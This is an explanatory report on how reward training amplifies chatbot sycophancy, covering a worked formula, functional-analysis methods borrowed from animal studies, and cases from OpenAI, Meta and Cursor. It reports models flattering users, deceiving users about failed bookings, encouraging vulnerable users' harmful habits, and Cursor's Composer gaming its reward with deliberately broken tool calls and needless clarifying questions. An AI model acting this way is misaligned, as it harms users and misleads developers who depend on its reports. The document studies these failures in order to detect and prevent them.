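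Preference training can also increase sycophancy when nobody has rewarded it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces an increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy to training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When the researchers trained the model to imitate only the preferred replies, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. Six methods that used both replies raised it at least as much as the original training. OLMo 3 was also the only family in Yang and colleagues' study whose scores rose on all three tests during preference training.

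The researchers conclude that OLMo 3 learned sycophancy from a difference between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected replies. The preferred replies didn't have to be openly sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, although the same technique worked against other unwanted behaviors. A developer who found more flattery after preference training could therefore find no examples in the data of users rewarding it.

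## Estimating how much training amplifies a small bias

Even if raters only modestly prefer answers that agree with them, training can greatly increase a chatbot's flattery or remove almost all of it, depending on the other rewards. Under idealized conditions, a short formula predicts which will happen.

### What one round of training does

Developers want higher rewards without changing the chatbot beyond recognition, so they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then tries to maximize

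average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones. It takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages these over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets the reward dominate. (*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, follows the same convention, but some papers use β for the inverse.)

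To find the best model, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. The average reward changes in proportion to

reward(A) − reward(B)

and the penalty changes in proportion to

β × [log(new(A)/old(A)) − log(new(B)/old(B))]

If the gain in reward were larger than the extra penalty, the move would be worth making. If it were smaller, the opposite move would be. At the best model the two are equal for every pair of answers, which means that reward − β × log(new/old) has the same value for all of them. Rearranging gives

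new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a proof that no other model does as well. If answers are either flattering or frank, and all answers of one kind earn the same reward, the formula becomes

new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(reward gap/β)

where the gap is the reward for flattery minus the reward for frankness.

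Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are flattering at first, so the odds are 1 to 9. The main reward is 0.4 lower for flattering answers. The user signal is 1 higher for them, and the developer multiplies it by a weight before adding it to the main reward. With β = 0.1, training has these effects:

| Weight on the user signal | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Flattering answers after training |
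|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | 55 | 86% |

At a weight of 0.4, the user signal exactly cancels the main reward's preference for frankness, and above that weight training favors the less frank response. Because the odds depend exponentially on the reward gap, even a small gap has a large effect, and each extra 0.1 of weight multiplies the odds of the less frank response by about 2.7.

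The user signal also has an effect below the threshold. At a weight of 0.2, flattery falls from 10% to 1.5%, but without the signal it would have fallen to 0.2%. The signal therefore leaves flattery about seven times as common as it would otherwise have been, but a developer who only compared the model before and after training would conclude that the signal was harmless.

In this example, β affects the size of the change but not its direction. With β halved, flattery rises to 45% instead of 23% at a weight of 0.5, and falls to 0.2% instead of 1.5% at a weight of 0.2. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A published weight, such as the ones Meta used for hearts, is therefore not enough to work out how strongly the training affected the model.

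### What repeated rounds add

If each round starts from the model the last one produced and penalizes departures from that model, each round multiplies the odds again. At a weight of 0.5, flattery rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94% over five rounds, ending at the same level as a single round with β = 0.02. If every round instead penalizes departures from the original model, and the rewards stay the same, the level of flattery that maximizes the training objective remains 23% however many rounds the developer runs.

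Theorists have studied a related loop, in which people pick the outputs they like and the next model learns from those. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that the outputs converge on those with the highest reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) gives a later proof, which assumes that the original model had some chance of producing these outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) covers the case where people's preferences also change. If the model and the preferences start close together, the odds of low-reward outputs shrink by at least a constant factor each round.

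Experiments suggest that amplification depends heavily on which model each round of training starts from. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, gushing tone. They then used DPO to train each model to prefer the latest version's answers over the original model's, as if users always liked the newest version best. These two traits tended to grow when each round built on the last, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model.

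Simply imitating the previous model's answers rarely strengthened a trait, and in one set of trials it did so in 12 of 270. Roe and colleagues didn't include sycophancy in the DPO experiments, but they consider it a natural candidate for amplification when a company keeps updating a model on user feedback.

Collecting new ratings can eventually slow the amplification of a bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes an experiment that retrained the reward model after each round, adding preference data from the latest chatbot. In the first three rounds, training quickly drove the share of biased answers toward 100%. By the fifth round, it had much less effect because the data contained fewer pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased. But the answers also improved more slowly, since bias and quality were strongly correlated in this experiment.

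### When human preferences lead to sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Agreeing answers don't all earn the same reward, so the researchers average exp(reward/β) separately for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common if the average is higher for agreeing answers, and less common if it is lower.

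When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. When it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the result. Suppose that every correction earns 0.2, and that agreeing answers earn 0 except for one in a hundred, which is unusually charming and earns 1. The average reward for agreement is then only 0.01. With β = 1, training reduces agreement from 10% of answers to 8.5%. With β = 0.1, training raises it to 77%, because the charming answers become common. A developer who scored a random sample of 64 agreeing answers before training would have a 53% chance of seeing no charming ones.

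How common a behavior becomes also depends on the starting model. If the model almost never endorses a certain false belief, even a large increase in the odds that it will leaves the behavior rare, at least after one round of training.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters' preferences. In the standard method for learning from comparisons, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. The reward therefore favors agreement on average if the log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over such pairs, are positive.

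Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is outrageous. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction. This result assumes that the reward model can reproduce people's preferences exactly. If it can't, the theory guarantees a reward for agreement only when the bias exceeds a margin for error.

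*Epistemic Traps* (2026) derives sycophancy from somewhat different conditions. Feedback has to favor agreement, and the learner has to treat honesty and agreement as opposite ends of one scale, so it can't learn to value them separately. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could give paid raters a shared bias that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove, but it doesn't measure whether this happens.

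Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. Users who click a thumbs-up button are normally rating answers to their own questions, so their feedback may be riskier than paid ratings.

They did test how often existing reward models favor agreement. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the rest as the number of answers grew. The average scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, even though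 a different model had written the scored answers.

These reward models favored correction on most questions, so whether training increases sycophancy overall depends on the mix of questions and the size of the gaps. Results also vary between open models. In tests by Yao and colleagues where a user objected without giving a reason, preference training made OLMo 2 abandon correct answers more often and Tülu 3 less often. The formula also assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, so its percentages are rough estimates.

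### A simulation in which users reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the whole feedback loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users and models that were small even for 2024. They placed their main model, Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, in four settings.

| Setting | What happens | What the model learned to do |
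|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful habit or urge, such as gambling or violence, and wants approval | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails, which the user can't see | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
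| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political position | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with a method related to DPO that doesn't need pairs of replies. Then they collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

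Before training, the model was almost entirely harmless outside the advice setting. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and adds, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

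The behavior sometimes spread to other settings. A model trained only on giving advice also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights, learned harmful behavior too.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's memory, described these users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage that group's harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

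This fits the formula, which applies to each request separately. Harmful encouragement would have earned a low average reward across all users. But the notes were part of the request, so the model could learn to answer users described as gullible differently from the rest. In a post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of such users in the data matters more than their share. Even 0.1% of a product's 10 million users would be 10,000 people.

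The model could also learn from clues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments where half the users rewarded harm, it learned even faster when the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. It made more mistakes when both groups began with identical messages and it had to infer the difference during the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and 20% of those with users who didn't.

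Public tests often missed the change. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests from the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues and a standard test for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original's. After training in the advice setting, the model scored as less sycophantic although its advice had become more harmful. The tests contained nothing to identify the user as someone who would reward harm, so they lacked the cues that the model had learned to respond to with harmful behavior.

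Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either. The reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user and only occasionally mentioned exploiting a vulnerable person.

### Whether real users would have the same effect

The obvious objection is that all of this feedback came from language models rather than real people. The researchers told the models how to play the users, including those who rated harmful replies highly. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and users who reliably have a good experience after taking a harmful step.

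They reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does, and that a small minority of real users may well reward harmful answers. Users may do this because they like having their views confirmed, rate an answer before its consequences appear, or don't know what the chatbot did. The 2% result suggests that a small minority would be enough to reinforce such answers. They add that collecting feedback from real users over many rounds would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

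The 2% result is a good answer to the claim that such users are too rare to matter, but it also comes from the simulation, where vulnerable users were easy to identify and always rewarded the same kind of answer. Real ratings are sparse and inconsistent, and a vulnerable person might not rate the answer at all. With less consistent rewards, the model might need many more examples to learn the difference between these users and others, or might not learn it.

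Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with users, because a model usually has no information about a paid rater but can get a lot about a user from the conversation. That comparison is plausible, but misleading evaluators about code is quite different from singling out vulnerable people.

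The closest later test on a real product's users is Meta's training on heart reactions, which had far milder effects than the simulation. However, Meta mainly reported averages, which could hide a change that affected one user in fifty. Anthropic found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average. This supports part of the premise, but it doesn't show that training on those ratings would teach a model to single out vulnerable users.

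Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is weak evidence that this training caused the harm, because companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people and have weaker safeguards.

### How small steps reach extreme behavior

The therapy model's path from sensible advice to praising theft resembles shaping. At first it almost never encouraged a crime, so the simulated users had almost no such answers to reward. But some of its ordinary answers were slightly more sympathetic to the harmful habit than others, and users gave those a thumbs-up. After training, the typical answer was more sympathetic, and the most sympathetic ones went further than before. Skinner raised his line on the wall as the dog's head rose, but here the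 standard rose automatically, because the best-rated sixteenth of conversations got a thumbs-up in every round, however extreme the answers had become.

The formula can raise the probability of any possible answer, however unlikely. If an answer starts at one in a billion and its odds grow 2.7-fold each round, it becomes as likely as not after about 21 rounds. In practice, a program that samples thousands of answers will probably never encounter it, and so can't reward it directly. Shaping helps explain how such an answer can still become common, because training on mildly encouraging answers also makes stronger encouragement more likely, until the model produces it often enough to be rated. In the researchers' filtering experiments, therapy models still became extreme after a filter had removed most of the openly harmful conversations from the training data.

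The simulated users followed the same instructions throughout, whereas real users might get used to flattery and send hearts only for stronger praise.

Developers can also get used to flattery that increases gradually. In the worked example, one round with a weight of 0.42 raises flattery from 10% to only 12%. If each round builds on the last, flattery reaches 45% after ten rounds and 86% after twenty, though no single round adds more than about 5 percentage points. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one could approve all twenty, even if nobody would have approved the last version at the start. Comparing each version with the original as well would make the drift much easier to see.

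The drift may eventually stop, because the reward gap shrinks if users notice the flattery and dislike it, or if answer quality falls far enough for the main reward to outweigh the user signal. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, strongly amplified traits often came with very short, repetitive sentences, which would probably put users off. But the models' coherence scores fell less with DPO than with the other training methods, so a model could become considerably more biased while still appearing to work well.

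## Finding which consequence maintains the behavior

Chatbot training usually combines several rewards, and a small bias in one of them can make the chatbot much more flattering. The flattery looks the same whichever reward produced it, so a developer who guesses wrong may drop a useful reward and keep the harmful one. Behavior analysts face the same problem with animals and people. They solve it with functional analysis, an experiment that varies the consequences of a behavior and counts how often the behavior occurs under each.

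### How a functional analysis works

*Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* (Fernandez and Martin, 2022) credits Skinner with the method's conceptual foundation and Iwata and colleagues with turning it into a standard protocol in 1982. Iwata's group developed the protocol to find out why some people with developmental disabilities injure themselves. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* lists four main kinds of session: attention, demand, alone and play. In attention sessions, an adult responds only when the person does the behavior. In demand sessions, the adult sets tasks and stops when the behavior occurs. In alone sessions, nobody responds. In play sessions, the person gets attention and toys without doing anything. If the behavior is most frequent in demand sessions, for example, the person is probably doing it to escape from tasks.

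Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues followed a similar plan with their five jumping dogs. They first defined a jump as the dog lifting both forelegs off the ground while touching the owner above the ankle, which left little room for opinion. They report 96% agreement between two observers who independently scored a sample of the videos.

The owners then ran five kinds of session in random order. Besides the attention and play sessions, they ran one in which jumping got the dog an object it wanted, one in which jumping got it a break from commands, and one in which the owner ignored the dog completely. The play sessions were the baseline, because the dog got a toy and regular attention whether or not it jumped.

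One dog's results were clear. It averaged 6.5 jumps when jumping got it the object and no more than 1.5 in any other kind of session. Another dog averaged 9.6 jumps for the object and 8 for attention, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.60). After comparing both with the remaining conditions, the researchers concluded that the object maintained this dog's jumping, but attention may have maintained it too.

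A third dog's results showed no clear pattern for 30 sessions. Over the next 20, it settled at about nine jumps whenever jumping got it the object. It may have been jumping for objects all along or learned to during the experiment. Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues warn that sessions of this kind have produced false positives with people, and that the test itself can give a behavior a new purpose.

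They repeated a design that Dorey and colleagues had published in 2012. That paper, *Decreasing Dog Problem Behavior With Functional Analysis*, reports that every dog jumped at significantly different rates in different conditions, and that the dogs jumped less once the researchers based the treatment on these results.

Watching a dog at home and noting what usually follows a jump is quick but can mislead. Kapla (2005), in *Assessing the effectiveness of descriptive and experimental analyses*, observed a dog named Stanley when his owners came home. They talked to him after 61% of his jumps and touched him after 71%, which makes attention look like the cause. But about two thirds or more of the attention came at other times, so Stanley could get plenty of it without jumping. Hall and colleagues similarly note that people may respond every time a dog chases its tail without affecting the behavior.

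### Attention in one case, escape in another

Dorey and colleagues (2009), in *Functional analysis and treatment of self-injury in a captive olive baboon*, studied a baboon that pulled out its hair and bit its hands and feet. It did this most when people responded with attention, so a keeper who hurried over to comfort it could have been making the injuries worse. Attention isn't always the main reinforcer. *Functional Analysis and Successful Treatment of a Captive Rhesus Macaque's Disruptive Behavior* (2021) describes a monkey that spent 24% of the time loudly shaking a toy while researchers worked in the room, mainly because the behavior was reinforced with food.

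Martin (2008), in *Functional analysis and treatment of human-directed undesirable behaviors in captive chimpanzees*, tested two chimpanzees that threw feces and spat at people. The first did this most when it brought juice and attention, though escape from something unpleasant also played a part. Martin taught this chimpanzee another way to ask for what it wanted and stopped rewarding the throwing and spitting, which reduced the behavior by 90%. None of the consequences Martin tested explained the second chimpanzee's behavior. Martin, Bloomsmith and colleagues (2011), in *Functional analysis and treatment of human-directed undesirable behavior*, reported on only one chimpanzee, for which the analysis had worked. Published cases may therefore make the method look more reliable than it is.

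The same treatment can have opposite effects depending on the reason for a behavior. Time-out, which briefly removes a child from company or activities, can reduce misbehavior that gets the child attention. But Kapla describes a 1997 study by Taylor and Miller in which time-out worsened the behavior of two students who misbehaved to escape, because it rewarded them with that escape.

One behavior can also have several reinforcers. Mehrkam, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Functional analysis and operant treatment of food guarding in a pet dog*, found that attention, access to items and relief from people all reinforced one dog's guarding. Different behaviors under one label can have separate causes too. Pace (2011), in *Assessment and treatment of multiple topographies of self-injury*, found this for one person's different forms of self-injury. Likewise, different rewards may maintain a chatbot's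 compliments and its agreement with false claims.

Kapla's experiments show how easily an analyst can miss the relevant consequence. Stanley and another dog, Elmo, both barked when their owners hugged. From observation, the dogs seemed to want either attention or for the owners to separate. Stanley did bark most when barking got him attention. When barking got Elmo attention, he barked about 37 times per 40 seconds of hugging, roughly 75% more than before the experiment. But when the owners separated without giving him attention, he barked more while they were apart than while they hugged.

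The owners then noticed that Elmo was looking at the top of a cabinet where they often kept his toys. When they put a toy on the floor, which was not part of the original plan, his barking fell sharply. He may have been barking for the toy, or it may just have distracted him.

Fernandez and Martin note that functional analysis takes a lot of time and labor and can test only consequences that people can give and take away. In four of the five zoo studies they list, the main reinforcer was attention or food from people. This may be partly because researchers can control attention and food more easily than a pleasant sensation or another animal's reaction.

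### Three tests for a chatbot

Removing the thumbs-up button wouldn't stop a finished chatbot from flattering people, because its weights no longer change. A functional analysis of a model therefore has to find out which reward strengthened the behavior during training and whether training without that reward would prevent it.

The developer still has to define the behavior first. "Flattering" is too vague, but two graders could probably agree on whether a reply praises the user's work without naming a specific strength. Nie and colleagues use even simpler measures for style, such as the number of emojis in a reply or whether it contains "I feel like".

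Agreement between graders can look better than it is when a behavior is rare. Suppose each of two graders labels 5% of replies as flattering. Even if they picked those replies at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of all replies. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 96% observed agreement and 90.5% expected by chance, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The graders would need a clearer definition before the developer could rely on their counts.

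The developer can then use three tests, which differ greatly in cost.

| Test | Main cost | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare versions saved after each training stage | Generating and labeling replies | When the behavior increased | Which reward or data in that stage increased it |
| Score matched pairs of replies with each reward model | Finding or writing the pairs | Whether a reward favors the behavior | How much training on that reward changed the chatbot |
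| Retrain without one signal | At least one extra training run per signal | Whether the signal increases the behavior in this model | Why users gave the signal |

Comparing saved versions of the model is a good first step because it needs no new training. Nie and colleagues track their style measures after the model learns from example answers, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. If flattery rose only during reinforcement learning, the example answers are probably not the cause, but any reward used in that stage could be.

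Matched pairs help narrow down which reward maintains the behavior. The developer takes two replies to the same request, one with the behavior and one without, and compares their scores under each reward. Pairs from the chatbot's own output are realistic, but a flattering reply may also be longer or clearer than the frank one. Adding a compliment to an existing reply, as in the audit of a signal, changes less, but the result may sound unnatural. Using both kinds of pairs guards against either problem.

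The average difference in score also roughly predicts how much a reward will change the behavior. If a reward adds 0.05 to the score gap between flattering and frank replies and β is 0.1, the formula for one round of training predicts that the reward will multiply the odds of flattery by exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65. If the measured change is much larger, the developer has probably missed something.

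Retraining gives the strongest evidence. The developer trains two copies of the model identically, except that one signal is left out of the reward for one copy. Meta has used this kind of design for other questions. For example, Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on requests from recent conversations and another on requests from older ones. In an A/B test, people used the version trained on recent requests 10.6% more than the other. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, so comparing the new version with the old one couldn't show which change was responsible.

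Because training involves chance, two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models, so the developer should repeat each run if possible. Detecting a small effect also takes many replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattery from 10% to 12%, the developer would need roughly 3,800 replies from each version. A smaller model makes the runs cheaper, but the result may not hold for the full-sized one.

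Leaving out one signal at a time can also fail when two signals reward the same behavior. Several reinforcers similarly maintained the guarding in Mehrkam and colleagues' dog. Suppose 10% of replies are flattering before training and β is 0.1. The main reward is 0.2 lower for flattering replies, while thumbs-up and hearts each add 0.6. Training with both signals makes nearly every reply flattering. Removing only thumbs-up or only hearts still leaves 86% flattering, while removing both leaves 1.5%. A developer who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered much.

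Testing every combination of signals would solve this, but the number of runs doubles with each added signal. With four signals, testing every combination takes sixteen runs, while leaving out one at a time takes five, including one with all four. It makes sense to first use matched pairs to find which signals favor the behavior, then retrain without any of them.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

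Cursor's coding model, Composer, developed two bad habits. One looks like incompetence and the other like caution, but both let it avoid a low score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company's live training can produce a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

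Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose a good result earns 1, a bad one earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of

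0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

so breaking the call is better. It stays better until the chance of success reaches 50%. Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples. If they also earn −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

A developer who saw only the broken calls might have given Composer more practice at writing valid ones. This would probably have helped little, because discarding examples would still have made broken calls worthwhile on hard tasks.

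Composer's other habit, putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, was harder to fix. It learned to do this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling sharply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the share. They couldn't punish all questions, because they wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous.

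A companion chatbot might ask needless questions because its developer rewarded continued conversation. Penalizing it for unfinished work, as a company might do with a coding assistant, would leave that reward in place. The developer would instead need to stop rewarding it for prolonging the conversation.

Cursor's explanation of both habits is plausible because it follows from how the reward worked, and a functional analysis would also start by identifying such a contingency. But Jackson and colleagues don't describe training a second copy of the model with the old reward for comparison. Cursor's model and the requests it receives change constantly, so other changes may have contributed to the recovery in editing.

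Jackson and colleagues also argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get things done and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is reasonable for code that visibly fails, but less reassuring for flattery, because a user who enjoys undeserved praise sees no problem to report.

### Emojis the reward model couldn't see

A developer can also test a reward by removing a feature from the text before it is scored. Nie and colleagues wanted to know why reinforcement learning made their character chatbot use more emojis. They suspected the reward model, so they removed all emojis from the text before the model scored it. A reply with ten emojis then got the same score as the same reply with none.

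Emoji use rose anyway, from an average of 0.2 per reply to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and that reinforcement learning could amplify this. Correcting the reward model would therefore not be enough, so they also began cleaning up the conversations used in training.

The experiment rules out a direct reward for emojis, but it doesn't fully establish that the conversation history was responsible. The reward model could still have given higher scores to an excited, affectionate tone. If emojis tend to accompany that tone, training for it could increase them even when they are hidden from the reward model. Nie and colleagues also don't report how much emoji use rose when emojis were visible to the reward model, so hiding them may have slowed the increase.

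A fuller experiment would use four copies of the chatbot, varying whether the reward model can see emojis and whether the earlier messages contain them. If emoji use stopped rising only when the earlier messages contained none, copying would be the better explanation. If it still rose when emojis were both hidden from the reward model and removed from the earlier messages, tone would be the leading explanation.

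Nie and colleagues had similar trouble with stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". They removed many of these phrases from both the example answers and the conversations used in reinforcement learning, and repetitive phrases fell by 60% in actual use. This fits their view that the chatbot copies what it reads. Because they cleaned both sources, though, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

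The same distinction matters for flattery. If a chatbot has praised a user in five earlier replies, it may do so again in the sixth because it is continuing a pattern. No longer rewarding praise would not remove those earlier replies from the training conversations.

### A reward that spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the most thorough public investigation of this kind, explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern.

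ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as any other ChatGPT response.

The instructions alone might still have been enough to bring out the goblins, or training might have rewarded them. OpenAI took replies from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins, matched them with replies to the same tasks that didn't, and compared their scores under each reward. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favoring replies with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, a common problem with naturally occurring pairs, but the comparison did identify which reward to investigate.

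The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in replies with and without those instructions. A model uses the same weights for all requests, so a habit learned under one set of instructions can spread to others. The idealized formula for training treats every request separately, so it would predict no change where the reward didn't apply.

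OpenAI thinks reused text helped the habit spread further. Some of the model's replies became example answers for later training, so a new model could learn to mention goblins without receiving the original reward. When the company searched GPT-5.5's example answers, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It later found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

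OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 once users could no longer choose the personality. GPT-5.5 never offered it, but had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

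OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with only the Nerdy reward removed, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from that reward and how much from reused text. The two causes would need different remedies, because removing a reward doesn't change examples that an earlier model has already written.

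## Testing for the change before release and watching for it afterwards

OpenAI found the cause of the goblins only after releasing the models that mentioned them. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a flattering chatbot can encourage a bad decision in its first conversation, so developers need to find flattery before release. The best-documented failure to do so is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released after testing it in several ways, even though some employees had noticed a problem.

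### The GPT-4o update, by date

OpenAI usually builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, published in the *New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that when these were A/B tested, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

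OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs without live users, also looked good. They covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, while its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

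The company also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". According to OpenAI, some of them felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users excessively. Three employees said that this team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion happened outside the formal testing. But if the team had already identified sycophancy, the company could have measured it before deciding.

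| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Company leaders receive puzzling emails from people who feel that ChatGPT understands them as nobody else has. Late in the month, OpenAI releases an update known internally as GG |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases HH to all users |
| April 27 | After complaints about absurd flattery, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH. Late that night, it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation |
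| April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

One user had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI states clearly that it added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had no sycophancy test in its release process, and launched the update because users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. It calls the launch the wrong decision.

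It is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each of the combined changes may have contributed. The company believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They write that teams examining HH "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. User feedback is the main suspected cause, but neither account describes retraining HH without the thumbs signal, so how much feedback contributed is unknown.

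Some of the sycophancy must also have had a source other than the new signal, possibly an earlier use of feedback. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Those updates included GG, which OpenAI had released about a month before it added the new signal. OpenAI went back to GG anyway because an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

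### Why the A/B test missed it

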